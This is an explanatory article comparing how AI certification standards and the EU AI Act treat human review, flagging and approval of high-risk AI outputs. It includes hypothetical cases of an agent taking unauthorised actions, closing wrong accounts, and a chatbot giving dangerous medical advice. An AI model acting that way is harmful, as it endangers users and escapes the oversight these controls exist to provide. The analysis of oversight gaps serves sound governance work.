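# Human review of high-risk AI outputs in AI certification standards

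## What a certification standard is, and what counts as a high-risk output

A certification standard is a published set of requirements that an independent auditor can use to check an organisation, a product or a system. An organisation that passes receives a certificate, which it can show to customers, insurers and regulators. Companies have held certificates for decades in areas such as quality management, food safety and information security. In the past few years, standards bodies and private firms have begun to offer them for artificial intelligence.

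An AI system in wide use produces more answers than anyone could read, and a few of them could do serious harm if they were wrong. Some AI standards address this problem. One remedy is to have software flag the risky answers for a person to examine. An organisation that does this also needs to log what the system did and tell users that they are dealing with AI. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents (programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own steps and operating other software), covers the subject most directly in requirement C007, "Flag high risk outputs for human review".

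### How certification works

ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, defines certification as written assurance from an independent body that a product, service or system "meets specific requirements". An organisation must be able to fail those requirements. ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility, offers only advice, so an auditor has nothing to certify against (ANSI, *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard*, 2010). ISO 9001, a standard on quality management, sets requirements, and certification bodies audit against them worldwide.

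The organization that writes a standard need not be the one that checks compliance with it. ISO issues no certificates and leaves the auditing to outside firms. Private organizations can also write standards, not only international bodies. *What is certification* (2021), published by IAF, the former association of the bodies that approve certifiers, mentions private schemes such as GLOBALG.A.P. alongside the ISO ones.

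AIUC-1 is a private scheme too. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed startup, launched it in July 2025 for specific AI agents. AIUC revises it every quarter, so interpreting a certificate requires knowing which release it refers to. ISO/IEC 42001 instead covers the management system through which an organisation governs its AI, including policies, lines of responsibility and procedures for handling risk. *What is AIUC-1* (2026), by Schellman, an audit firm that assesses companies against AIUC-1, describes ISO/IEC 42001 as applying to the whole enterprise and AIUC-1 to a single use.

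An AIUC-1 assessment starts with the parties setting its scope by defining the product or agent to be assessed, according to Sensiba's *AIUC-1*, from another audit firm. Schellman reports that a company with several agents typically starts with those that have the most autonomy, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, by a cybersecurity executive, notes that AIUC-1 does not define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as one and which one to certify. A certificate for "the agent" that does not mention tools, model versions or data flows probably does not cover what the buyer will use.

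Then comes the evidence. AIUC gave a worked example in July 2026, when it answered a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The example in AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* is an agent that might attempt an unauthorised refund or use the wrong payment tool. The pieces fit together like this:

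- The requirement is the outcome. Here it is D003, under which the organisation must keep the agent from taking unauthorised actions through other software.
- The controls are the measures that bring the outcome about: a list of approved tools and a check on each call to them, a cap on transactions, a record of every call and, if the organisation chooses to add it, a person's approval for sensitive actions.
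- The evidence is what the auditor looks at, such as the configuration of the tool check, the caps in force and the call records. A separate test then tries to make the agent overstep.

A written policy that a manager approves large refunds shows only that the policy exists, while three months of approval records, including some refusals, are good evidence that managers followed it. Auditors call the first the design of a control and the second its operating effectiveness, and AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that case studies of real deployments should demonstrate both.

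Schellman estimates that the whole AIUC-1 process takes four to eight weeks for most organisations. AIUC's staff look for gaps, help the company close them, and then run technical tests in which they try to provoke invented facts, data leaks and unsafe actions. An outside auditor assesses the controls, and AIUC reviews the material and issues the certificate. The audit recurs every year, with technical retests each quarter.

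An AI agent can change a lot in a year. In the same submission, AIUC lists changes that should prompt a reassessment of a system, including a new model version, an edited system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model), an added tool and a different threshold for human approval. A company could make all four changes in an afternoon. A certificate therefore applies only to the configuration that the auditor and the testers saw.

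Accreditation is the formal recognition, generally by a specialised accreditation body, that a certifier works to international standards. ISO notes that accreditation is not compulsory and that an unaccredited certifier is not necessarily a bad one. The American accreditation body ANAB granted its first accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 in September 2024, according to Sensiba. DNV's *ISO accreditation vs ISO certification* explains that, for standards from outside ISO, the scheme owner often governs accreditation itself. AIUC does this for AIUC-1.

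### Laws, guidance and audit reports

Buyers of AI systems meet several other documents that look like certification standards and do different work.

Legal duties apply whether or not a company seeks certification. The EU AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, places such duties on the companies that build and use certain systems. AIUC states that AIUC-1 does not replace a financial institution's legal obligations. In some industries, however, a law or contract requires certification, according to ISO.

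Guidance is not binding. The best-known example for AI is the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency. An organisation can follow it and say so, but Zeltser notes that it has no direct certification path, which leaves it in much the same position as ISO 26000. It still has influence because certifiable standards draw on it. AIUC-1 is one example, according to Fieldguide (2026), a company that sells AI agents to audit and advisory firms.

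SOC 2 is a report by an independent accountant on the controls around a company's service, covering security and sometimes availability, confidentiality, privacy and the integrity of processing. It causes the most confusion because people in the software business routinely speak of being "SOC 2 certified". Pierce (2026), in *What Is SOC 2 Compliance*, calls it the report that most online software companies get asked for during a sale. *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by Blanco and Best on the US Department of Labor's website, lists the contents of a Type 2 report: a description of the system, a written assertion by management that the description is fair and the controls worked, the auditor's opinion on that assertion, and the tests and their results. A Type 2 report covers a period of time, and only people who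 know enough about the system to understand the report are supposed to use it.

A reader of a SOC 2 report can see that the auditor tested a particular control and what the result was. A certificate gives only the verdict, and anyone who wants the detail has to ask for the audit report. AIUC made a similar distinction in July 2026, when it wrote that certification "should not be treated as synonymous with assurance". It said that certification ordinarily indicates conformity with stated criteria, while assurance is a judgement on whether the controls for a defined use are well designed and working. The terms are not yet settled, though. Three months later, AIUC and the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2, announced a joint product that *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) describes as an "assurance certification".

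A company may hold several of these. Fieldguide announced its AIUC-1 certificate in May 2026, on top of an ISO 42001 certificate and a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The AIUC-1 certificate gives customers some information about how the agents behave under attack, the ISO 42001 certificate covers how the company governs its AI, and the SOC 2 report covers how well it protects the service around the agents. Certification doesn't guarantee that a person at the company reviews the agent's riskier answers, because C007, the requirement that covers this review, is optional.

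### High-risk systems and high-risk outputs

The EU AI Act applies the term "high-risk" to a whole system, based on its maker's intended use. Software that filters job applications is high-risk, and software that scores people's creditworthiness generally is too. The label applies before the system has produced any output, and the legal duties that follow cover the whole system.

AIUC-1 uses a much smaller unit, the individual output. A high-risk output is a single answer, document, recommendation or proposed action that could cause serious harm if it were wrong or inappropriate. Under requirement C001, an organisation draws up a risk taxonomy, a list of the kinds of harm its agent could do, with severity levels and thresholds for flagging and human review. The standard's examples include safety-critical instructions, legal recommendations and financial advice, as well as offensive, biased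 or deceptive content. The organisation then looks for outputs that fall into the categories it has listed.

An AI system that is not high-risk under the Act can still produce a high-risk output. For example, a furniture shop's chatbot that answers questions about delivery times would not be classified as high-risk. Suppose a customer tells it that a toddler has swallowed the button battery from a lamp's remote control, and it replies that small objects usually pass by themselves. If the customer relies on that reply, the child could die, because a swallowed button battery can burn through a child's gullet within hours.

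Now take a system that filters job applications, which is high-risk under the Act every minute it runs. Most of what it produces is dull: a graduation date that it reads off a CV, a merged duplicate, a note that a form lacks a signature. Mistakes in these are mostly a nuisance. The output that deserves a person's attention is the recommendation to reject a qualified applicant because the software misread a career break. (One could argue that every rejection deserves it, since each matters to the person who gets it. An organisation has to settle that in its taxonomy.)

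A company that confuses high-risk systems with high-risk outputs may learn that its chatbot falls outside the Act's high-risk class and conclude that nobody needs to check what the chatbot tells people. Or it may have a high-risk system and send every output to reviewers, which soon becomes impossible. If a system gives 20,000 answers a day and each takes five minutes to review, reading them all would take more than 200 people working eight-hour days. If the company flags one answer in 200 for review, one person can nearly keep up.

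Classifying outputs rather than uses also changes who decides what counts as high-risk. Legislators wrote the Act's list of high-risk uses, whereas under AIUC-1 the organisation writes its own list of high-risk outputs. Because the organisation also pays the reviewers, it has a reason to keep the list short.

For agents, "output" has to include actions as well as text. Schellman writes that an agent may go through hundreds of cycles of deciding and acting before a person sees a result, "if they see it at all". The final message can be harmless ("Your account is now up to date") even if an earlier step did damage, such as deleting a record. AIUC therefore recommends monitoring the sequence of actions and their consequences as well as the final output.

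### Where the person comes in

"Human in the loop," the usual phrase for a person's role, is too vague to be very useful because it can refer to at least four arrangements, which prevent different problems.

In review before release, the system holds a flagged output until a person has examined it and decided what to do. This can stop a bad answer from reaching anybody, but it causes a delay that rules it out in some of the worst cases. The parent of the toddler cannot wait for a shop assistant to work through a queue, so it is better to block the answer automatically and show an emergency number. AIUC-1 allows this under C005, which covers high-risk outputs specific to an agent and suggests responses that include blocking high-severity outputs and flagging medium-risk ones for review.

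In review after release, the user already has the output when the reviewer reads it. The reviewer may check flagged items or a sample, which AIUC-1 suggests under C008, its monitoring requirement. The company can't take the output back, but it can write to the customer, correct the record and fix whatever caused the mistake. That is enough when the mistake is a wrong delivery date, but it doesn't help in the battery example. C007 doesn't specify whether review comes before or after release, so two companies could both meet it while giving their users very different protection.

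Human approval applies to actions. For example, an agent can propose a refund but cannot issue it until a person consents. An alert that a manager can ignore while the refund goes through is a flag and should not count as approval. AIUC treats approval as one of several options for consequential actions, along with value limits, a rule that two people must agree, and automated monitoring. For many small refunds, a value limit may well work better than having a tired manager approve each one.

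Human oversight, the widest of the four, covers all the ways people understand, monitor, correct and stop a system. AIUC's submission includes a demanding version, in which staff can pause an agent, revoke its permissions or put it into a safe state, and the organisation tests whether that intervention works. The EU AI Act also requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively. A company could have all of this, including trained staff, a dashboard and a working stop button, without anyone having read the answer about the battery.

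## What the standards require and what they leave optional

AIUC-1 makes human review optional in two ways. A company can skip C007 altogether, or adopt it without having people review what the software flags.

The other standards and the EU AI Act take different approaches but have similar requirements. Most require that a person be able to intervene, but very few require that a person review the outputs.

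### The text of C007

In the release of 15 July 2026, C007 asks an organisation to "implement an alerting system that flags high-risk outputs for human review". Three controls sit under that sentence:

- C007.1 (core) is a written definition of a high-risk output, drawn from the company's risk taxonomy.
- C007.2 (core) is automatic detection, for example with a content filter, a risk score or a classification model.
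- C007.3 (supplemental) is the review itself: assigned reviewers, an escalation route for complex cases, a queue with response times, a record of decisions and a regular check on whether the workflow is effective.

"Should" is stronger in AIUC-1 than in ISO documents, which can mislead readers who are used to ISO's terms. ISO uses "shall" for a requirement, "should" for a recommendation and "may" for a permission. AIUC-1 sorts its controls into "shoulds" and "mays". A company that adopts an AIUC-1 requirement has to show the auditor evidence for the "shoulds", which are the core controls, while the "mays" are optional.

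myctrl.tools' *Flag high risk outputs*, an unofficial copy of the requirement as it stood in April 2026, lists typical evidence for each control. For the definition, it is a policy that sets the criteria, such as a threshold for financial advice, a list of sensitive fields (medicine, law, safety) or a trigger for damage to reputation. For detection, it is a screenshot of code or configuration: a keyword list, an if/then rule, the cut-off score of a classifier. For the workflow, it is a runbook that names reviewers and escalation paths, a ticket queue that tracks pending reviews, targets for response times, or a procedure for documenting decisions.

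Suppose the furniture shop adopts C007 and implements only the core controls. It writes a policy that classes medical emergencies as high-risk, and it shows the auditor a rule that posts an alert to a staff channel when "swallowed" and "battery" appear in the same conversation. The shop now has evidence for both core controls, but neither requires it to decide who reads the channel, how soon, or what that person should do about a customer who has already received a bad answer. A strict auditor could object that a flag "for human review" presupposes a human reviewer, but only the wording of the requirement, not that of the core controls, would support the objection.

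Although C007 has "human review" in its title, it can easily be read as a requirement that software can meet without a human reviewer. Aguardic's *AIUC-1 Has 51 Requirements. Here's Which Ones You Can Actually Automate* (2026) sorts the 49 requirements then in force into 23 that software can enforce and 26 that need human work, and it places C007 among the 23. Aguardic sells compliance software, so it has an obvious interest in a long list of automatable requirements, but its classification is a fair reading of C007's core controls.

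The text has moved slightly towards human review during 2026. The check on the workflow's effectiveness is new and doesn't appear in the copy at myctrl.tools, where the examples for C007.3 stop at documenting review decisions. However, AIUC added the check to a supplemental control, so it is optional. Between March and July, AIUC also added two requirements, one on leaked credentials and one on insecure code written by agents, but neither involves a human reviewer. AIUC scheduled its next release for 15 October 2026. Certificates issued against that release may be based on different wording, and AIUC's public changelog would show the changes.

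### The mandatory requirements around it

C007 takes its criteria from the risk taxonomy required under C001, which is mandatory. myctrl.tools' *Define AI risk taxonomy* lists a three-month cycle for C001 and a twelve-month cycle for C007. The taxonomy, which the company must keep up to date, can include thresholds for human review. A company can therefore write that answers above a certain severity go to a person, then decline C007, the optional requirement to build a way of sending them there. An auditor ought to ask what happens to those answers, since a threshold is hard to call a control if the company has no way to act on it.

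The requirements for logging and disclosure are stricter than those for human review. The same unofficial copy lists E015 (*Log model activity*) and E016 (*Implement AI disclosure mechanisms*) as mandatory. A company must keep records of what its system did and tell people that they are dealing with AI. A core control under E016 is to disclose when an agent acts on its own, such as by carrying out a task "without human oversight". AIUC-1 thus expects a company to tell customers when an agent is working unsupervised, even though it doesn't require a person to supervise the agent.

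If the shop did only what is mandatory here, the parent would see a notice that the chatbot is an AI, and the shop would have a log of the conversation. After an accident, the shop could use the log to find out exactly what the chatbot had told the parent.

The standard also has other protections. C003, on harmful outputs, has a core control for guardrails on advice, such as restricting high-risk recommendations in sensitive fields, and a chatbot with a good guardrail would not have given the answer. AIUC-1 also relies heavily on tests. Aguardic counts six separate requirements for quarterly assessments by outside parties, which cover attacks, harmful and out-of-scope answers, invented facts, tool calls and risks particular to the customer. The standard focuses on preventing bad outputs and treats human review of individual outputs as optional. This may be the better approach for common and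 foreseeable harms, but it is weaker against questions that no tester thought of, such as one a customer could easily ask about a lamp, a remote control and a toddler.

### Other places where people enter

AIUC labels C007, C008 and C009 as optional but not C005, which covers high-risk outputs specific to the agent. This suggests that C005 is mandatory. Its core controls are detecting these outputs and responding to them, for example by blocking or flagging them. Its supplemental controls include an escalation procedure that defines when human review is necessary, with approval workflows for borderline cases. C007 also includes flagging in its core controls and leaves the arrangements for a reviewer outside them.

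The two requirements differ somewhat on the purpose of human review. Under C007, high-risk outputs go to a person, whereas in C005's example medium-risk outputs do, because the software blocks the highest-risk ones. A company that adopts both needs to specify in its risk taxonomy which outputs people review. Otherwise, its reviewers will get either outputs that the software has already blocked or none from the highest risk level.

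The wording also leaves a small gap. The core control in C005 refers to flagging content "for review", and the one in C008, the optional monitoring requirement, refers to sampling outputs "for review", but neither specifies that the reviewer must be human. A company that had a second AI model check the flagged or sampled outputs could argue that it had met both. AIUC-1 spells out workflows with human reviewers only in supplemental controls, including one in A004, on confidential information, which suggests human review of outputs that may contain sensitive material.

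C009, also optional, lets users intervene. Its core controls require ways to pause, stop or redirect the system and to report problems, all of which must work across devices and be accessible to people with disabilities. Regular staff review of the feedback, and fixes based on it, are supplemental. C009 suits an agent whose work the user can watch and judge. Someone who sees a travel-booking agent about to book Birmingham, Alabama, instead of Birmingham, England, will press stop. The parent in the battery example has no reason to, because they don't know the answer is wrong.

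According to Aguardic, D003, which covers unauthorised actions through other software, is mandatory, as are the other three reliability requirements. Its core controls are automatic, and human approval for sensitive operations (D003.4) is supplemental. AIUC-1's examples of such operations are high-risk actions, multi-step tool calls and operations beyond what the agent may do on its own.

A company covers the core of D003 for an agent that is allowed to close customer accounts if it puts the "close account" function on the approved list, has the software check that each account number exists, and caps closures at twenty a day. The agent can still close the wrong twenty accounts every day until somebody complains. Outside testers might find the fault, since myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing of tool calls* lists that testing as mandatory every three months, but the agent could close about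 1,800 wrong accounts between tests.

Even a company that adopts D003.4 can undermine it by letting a person approve all future operations of some type without limiting the parameters. Guidance from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns against these "wildcard trust grants", which remove oversight from the whole class of operations with one click. AIUC-1 doesn't rule them out, and an auditor who saw only the approval screen would miss them.

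No core control of a mandatory requirement in the July text obliges a person to examine an individual output. People must approve changes to the system, sign off tests before launch and review internal processes every quarter, but these duties all concern the system as a whole.

### ISO/IEC 42001, HITRUST and the AI Controls Matrix

ISO/IEC 42001 also lets the organisation select its controls, but requires it to justify the selection. The organisation assesses its risks, chooses controls to treat them, and compares those controls with the reference list in Annex A. It then writes a statement of applicability that gives its reasons for including or excluding each control, and an auditor can challenge bad reasons.

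Annex A doesn't name human review as a control. The closest part is A.9, on the use of AI systems, under which the organisation documents its processes for responsible use, sets objectives for that use and keeps to the system's intended purpose. Annex B, which gives guidance on implementing the controls, suggests human reviewers who check the system's outputs and have authority to override its decisions. It also includes people with an oversight role among the staff whose skills the organisation should document. An organisation that leaves out a control on responsible use must explain why in its statement of applicability, but it doesn't have to justify departing from the Annex B guidance, so it can adopt the control without human reviewers and give no explanation.

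A company's own circumstances can still make review binding under ISO/IEC 42001. The standard begins with an analysis of the organisation's situation, and Validaitor, which sells AI compliance software, advises companies in its documentation to check their contracts for terms that affect how they develop or deploy AI. If a hospital's contract requires a clinician to read every letter the system drafts, that term belongs in the analysis, and the auditor can ask how the company meets it. Validaitor also advises companies to record any shortage of skills, money or equipment that affects how they use AI. On that reading, a company with too few people to review its riskier outputs should record that shortage.

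ISO and its sister body IEC also set out to write ISO/IEC 42105, a separate guidance document on human oversight of AI systems. Such guidance can help a company design its review process and help an auditor ask better questions, but like ISO 26000, it offers only advice.

HITRUST, an American organisation whose security certification is common in health care, has a draft requirement on human intervention, numbered 12.09abAISecSystem.3. Assessors check whether an AI application lets operators evaluate the model's outputs and intervene in actions that the model starts, "when necessary". The requirement is about the ability to intervene, so an application with a screen where operators can read and stop what the model proposes has the feature even on days when nobody opens the screen. The draft leaves the organisation to decide when intervention is necessary.

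HITRUST requires more proof than AIUC-1 does, though. It scores each requirement at several levels of maturity, from having a policy to managing the results. To score at the "measured" level, the organisation must complete reviews, tests or audits of how well the control works. At the "managed" level, the assessor looks for a process, written or unwritten, for dealing with the problems found, and checks how often the organisation has applied it. To score highly, a hospital would have to show that its operators can stop the model in practice, and what it did when they couldn't. AIUC-1 mentions this kind of check only as an example within C007.3.

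The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* accompany the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls for organisations that build or use AI. The alliance, a non-profit body, released version 1.1 of the matrix in the summer of 2026 (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). The matrix's governance controls include human supervision. Human supervision can also enter an audit through control A&A-04, under which the organisation verifies that it complies with every standard, law and contract relevant to the audit, and the auditor examines how it identified them. The guidelines also have the auditor check whether anyone has audited a product's AI features for risks such as gaps in explainability, integration bugs and misuse.

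An audit against the matrix therefore covers a duty to review that a law or contract imposes. Like ISO/IEC 42001, the matrix is fairly good for checking whether a company keeps promises it has already made to someone else. The furniture shop has promised nobody that a person will read its chatbot's answers, so neither A&A-04 nor its counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001 would give an auditor much basis for requiring that review.

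### The EU AI Act

The Act divides its duties between the provider, who develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it in the course of work. Article 14 is mainly for providers. They must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider builds some of these measures into the product and specifies others for the deployer to carry out. Together they have to enable the people in charge to:

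- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence shows that it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the support they need.

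If an employer receives 400 applications and its software rejects 350 of them, Article 14 requires that the recruiter be able to open, understand and reverse any rejection. Article 26(2) requires that the recruiter have the training to judge the rejections and the authority to overrule them. Neither article requires the recruiter to open any of them.

Effective oversight seems to require checking at least some outputs, since an overseer who reads none of them won't notice a malfunction. The Act also obliges deployers to monitor how the system operates, and an employer who let the software run for a year without checking any rejections would have trouble defending that. But checking a sensible sample would address this concern, and the applicant whose career break was misread may well not be in the sample.

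The provider's instructions can create a stricter duty. Article 26(1) requires deployers to follow the instructions for use, which must describe the oversight measures. If the instructions say that a recruiter must confirm every rejection, customers are bound to do that. Providers have reasons to include such a requirement, because it moves some of the responsibility to the customer, but they also have a reason to leave it out, because customers bought the software to avoid reading every application.

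Article 14(5) is the only provision in the Act itself that requires people to examine individual outputs. It covers remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that compares faces in a railway station with a watch list. The deployer may not act or make a decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Matches that the deployer ignores do not need this review.

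The rule doesn't apply to systems for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the two-person check disproportionate. These are the fields where a false match can do the most damage, and they probably include many of the systems the rule would otherwise cover. The Act's preamble reduces the burden further, since one of the two people may be the system's operator and it can be enough for the system's log to record the separate verifications automatically. Still, Article 14(5) creates an obligation to review and specifies the output, the timing, and the number and qualifications of the reviewers, none of which C007 specifies.

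None of these oversight duties applies yet. The EU amended the Act's timetable in 2026 through a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which it published on 24 July according to Ergomania, a design agency that follows the Act. Modulos' *AI governance that runs on a schedule*, from a seller of compliance software, gives the same new date for high-risk systems and lists the earlier stages. Put together, the timetable is:

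- August 2024: the Act entered into force.
- February 2025: the bans on certain practices took effect.
- August 2025: duties began for providers of general-purpose AI models.
- August 2026: the Act became generally applicable, including the transparency duties of Article 50.
- December 2027: duties begin for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those that filter job applications or assess creditworthiness.
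- August 2028: duties begin for high-risk AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

Guides written before the amendment give the wrong year for enforcement. In March 2026, for example, Aguardic expected enforcement to begin that August. The amendment puts the EU's requirements in an order similar to AIUC-1's. Companies in the EU already have to tell people about AI, and the duty to let people oversee it starts at least sixteen months later.

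The draft European standard *prEN 18229-1* will fill in the detail of the Act's requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight. Its logging part has separate provisions for remote biometric identification, with entries for the period of use, the reference database and the input data. Once the EU cites the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. The standard can clarify for providers what "effective" oversight means, but it can't turn Article 14 into a duty to read every output, because a standard doesn't change the law it supports.

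### Should review be optional?

AIUC-1 has to fit very different products, which is a good reason to leave human review optional. Aguardic reports that ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, was the first company to get the certificate. A voice agent can't pause a phone call while a reviewer checks its next sentence. Users of coding agents often read the code themselves, and automated tests may catch mistakes that a reviewer would miss. An agent that only gives out opening hours would produce no high-risk outputs to review. A single mandatory workflow would suit few of these companies, and the rest would build a review process only to pass the audit.

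Compulsory review can also do harm. NHIMG, which publishes a trade journal on machine and AI agent identities, argues that requiring approval for every call an agent makes through MCP, a common protocol for connecting agents to other software, "usually creates false confidence rather than real control". Its reason is that approvals for harmless calls slow everyone down and people start to look for ways round the check.

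These arguments count against reviewing everything, which hardly anyone proposes. NHIMG itself considers human approval valuable for destructive changes, large data exports, and changes to billing or access, but says simple read-only tasks can remain automatic. Elsewhere it says that no universal standard specifies exactly when approval should be mandatory, and that the threshold should rise with the damage an action could do. The lack of an agreed threshold is not a major obstacle to requiring approval. AIUC-1 already has each company set its own severity grades under C001, and it could also require each company to set and follow its own approval threshold.

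The variety of products is not enough reason to leave human review optional, because AIUC-1 already adjusts some requirements to the type of product. The copy at myctrl.tools assigns the testing of tool calls to agents with an "automation" capability, whereas it labels C007 "universal". AIUC could require human approval for agents that can delete records or move money, and human review for those that give medical or legal advice, without requiring either for an agent that only gives out opening hours.

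Human review is an ongoing expense, and it costs the most at companies whose agents produce many risky outputs. Those companies have the strongest reason to opt out of C007, though their customers need it most. A customer who sees only the certificate can't tell such a company from one that opted out because its agent is harmless.

On balance, leaving C007 optional is defensible, at least for agents that can't do anything drastic. It is much harder to defend leaving C007.3 optional for companies that adopt C007. A company that has volunteered to flag outputs for human review should have to say who will review them and how soon. Making C007.3 a core control would add little work for a careful company, which will have named a reviewer anyway. It might lead some other companies to drop C007, and they might then drop the detection as well, which would be a real loss if their engineers were learning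 from the alerts. But a customer is probably better off knowing that a company has no human review than wrongly believing that someone reads the flagged outputs.

The table sets out where the texts stand. "Obligatory" refers to the examination of an individual output by a person.

| Standard or law | What triggers review | Is review obligatory? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 C007 | An output that meets the company's own high-risk criteria | No. The requirement is optional, and the review workflow within it is supplemental | Criteria and detection settings; if the company chooses the workflow, a runbook, a queue or response targets |
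| AIUC-1 C005 | An output that the software grades as medium-risk, or a borderline case | No. Flagging is an example in a core control; the escalation procedure is supplemental | Detection and response settings; an escalation procedure if the company has one |
| AIUC-1 C009 | A user who pauses, stops or redirects the system, or reports a problem | No. The requirement is optional, and it relies on users | Working controls for intervention and feedback |
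| AIUC-1 D003 | A sensitive operation through other software | No. The requirement is mandatory, but human approval is supplemental | Tool permissions, limits and call logs; an approval workflow if the company has one |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's own risk assessment, objectives and contracts | No. Human reviewers appear in the guidance | Statement of applicability and documented processes for responsible use |
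| HITRUST, draft requirement | An operator's judgement that intervention is necessary | No. Operators must be able to evaluate and intervene | Proof that the ability exists; for higher scores, tests of effectiveness and treatment of the problems found |
| AI Controls Matrix, A&A-04 | A law, standard or contract that calls for review | Only where one of those makes it so | The process by which the organisation identifies its obligations |
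| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | The overseer's judgement, or the provider's instructions | Not in general. Oversight must be possible, and competent people must have charge of it | The provider's technical documentation and instructions; the deployer's assignment of trained staff |
| EU AI Act, Article 14(5) | An intention to act on a remote biometric match | Yes, by two people separately, with exceptions for police, border, migration and asylum uses | Logs that identify the people who verified the match |

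## Deciding which outputs to flag, and detecting them

C007's two core controls are a written definition of a high-risk output (C007.1) and automatic detection (C007.2). The definition has to come first, because nobody can count a detector's mistakes without knowing what it should have flagged. Neither control sets a minimum detection rate or requires the company to measure its detection rate, so a company could meet the requirement with a detector that misses most of the outputs its policy defines as high-risk.

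### From severity grades to written rules

A company can borrow an existing severity scale for the risk taxonomy that C001 requires. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, for example, rates reported AI incidents in 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. But the tracker rates harm after the event, whereas a flagging rule has to be applied before anyone knows what a reply will lead to. The scale also rates incidents one at a time, so it leaves out harm that builds up across many. If an assistant told 10,000 customers they could claim $20 less than they were entitled to, none of those errors would count as a serious incident.

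The company therefore has to turn its severity grades into features that software can find in a reply or look up. The most useful are the subject, the amount of money involved, whether anyone can undo the result, how vulnerable the user is, and how uncertain the answer is. Published guidance supports several of these. *Human Approval for High-Risk Actions*, from the AI evaluation company LatticeFlow AI, lists significant and irreversible consequences as grounds for requiring human approval. AWS's *Identify human oversight opportunities* recommends review where errors could have significant consequences and where quality is hard to judge. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Risks and harms* adds that opaque AI systems may be unsuitable where the law requires a reason for a decision.

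Take an invented American health insurer whose assistant sends members 100,000 replies a day. The insurer gives every reply one of four grades:

- Block: the software withholds the reply and sends a fixed message instead.
- Hold: the reply waits until a reviewer has examined it.
- Flag: the reply goes out, and a reviewer reads it afterwards.
- Release: the reply goes out, and nobody reads it unless it turns up in a sample.

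C007 would count a held reply as flagged too, and so do the calculations further down. The insurer's written rules might read:

- Subject: block any reply that tells a member to delay urgent care, or to start, stop or change the dose of a medicine.
- Money: hold any statement about whether the plan covers a treatment that costs more than $5,000, and flag it if the treatment costs between $200 and $5,000.
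- Reversibility: hold any action that the insurer can't undo within a day.
- Vulnerability: if a reply would otherwise get only a flag, hold it when the member has mentioned a serious illness, a pregnancy or a sick child.
- Uncertainty: flag any reply about benefits for which the software finds no supporting clause in the plan, or finds two that conflict.

| Reply or proposed action | Grade | Reason |
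|---|---|---|
| "Tightness in the chest after exercise is usually muscular. Rest for a day and see how you feel." | Block | The member could die if this is wrong, and waiting for a reviewer would use up time. The fixed message gives the emergency number. |
| "Your plan covers the knee replacement in full, and you don't need prior authorisation." | Hold | The member could end up owing $30,000. Waiting until the afternoon for an answer does no harm. |
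| Cancel the member's policy from midnight, as the member asked | Hold | The member may not be able to rejoin on the same terms. |
| "Your plan pays for 12 physiotherapy sessions a year, and you have used nine." | Flag | Two plan documents give different limits. A mistake would cost the member about $120, which the insurer can refund. |
| "The claim form asks for the date of treatment and the provider's name." | Release | At worst, the member fills in the form again. |

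The insurer holds the reply about the knee because of what would happen if it were wrong, even though it may be correct. The reply doesn't mention a price, so the rule works only if the software can look up what a knee replacement costs. If the member asking about physiotherapy had said they were recovering from a stroke and would stop going when the sessions ran out, the vulnerability rule would turn the flag into a hold.

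The $5,000 threshold is arbitrary, and a bill for $4,900 would ruin some members. The insurer still needs a threshold and should record why it chose this one. According to myctrl.tools, typical evidence for C001 includes a log of quarterly reviews that shows which categories and thresholds changed, why, and who approved the changes. An auditor could tell from such a log if the insurer had raised the threshold to $20,000 just after a month in which reviewers fell behind.

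Checks against a company's own list of high-risk actions are unreliable if the list is incomplete. LatticeFlow AI's evaluation measures what share of the high-risk actions named by the operator have an approval step. It reports any other risky actions it finds, but they don't affect the score. An insurer that didn't list policy cancellation could therefore get full marks even if its assistant cancelled policies without human approval.

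### Keyword rules and trained classifiers

A keyword rule searches for words or patterns. It takes almost no compute to run, and anyone can see why it flagged a reply. These rules work very well on structured data. For example, the software can detect when the assistant is about to call the function that cancels a policy, so a rule can catch every such call.

Rules do much worse on ordinary language. A rule for "chest pain" would flag "Your plan covers an ambulance for chest pain" and miss a reply about "a tight feeling under the ribs". With more phrases, the rule would miss fewer replies but flag more harmless ones. Technical vocabulary also causes trouble. *ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for ways to obscure high "haircuts", which in finance are reductions in an asset's value to allow for risk. Someone who asks how to hide them may be planning to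 mislead investors.

A trained classifier is a model that has learned from labelled examples to give each text a risk score. The company picks a threshold, and the software flags every text that scores above it. A classifier can recognise a risky reply in unfamiliar wording, but it does badly on material unlike its training examples.

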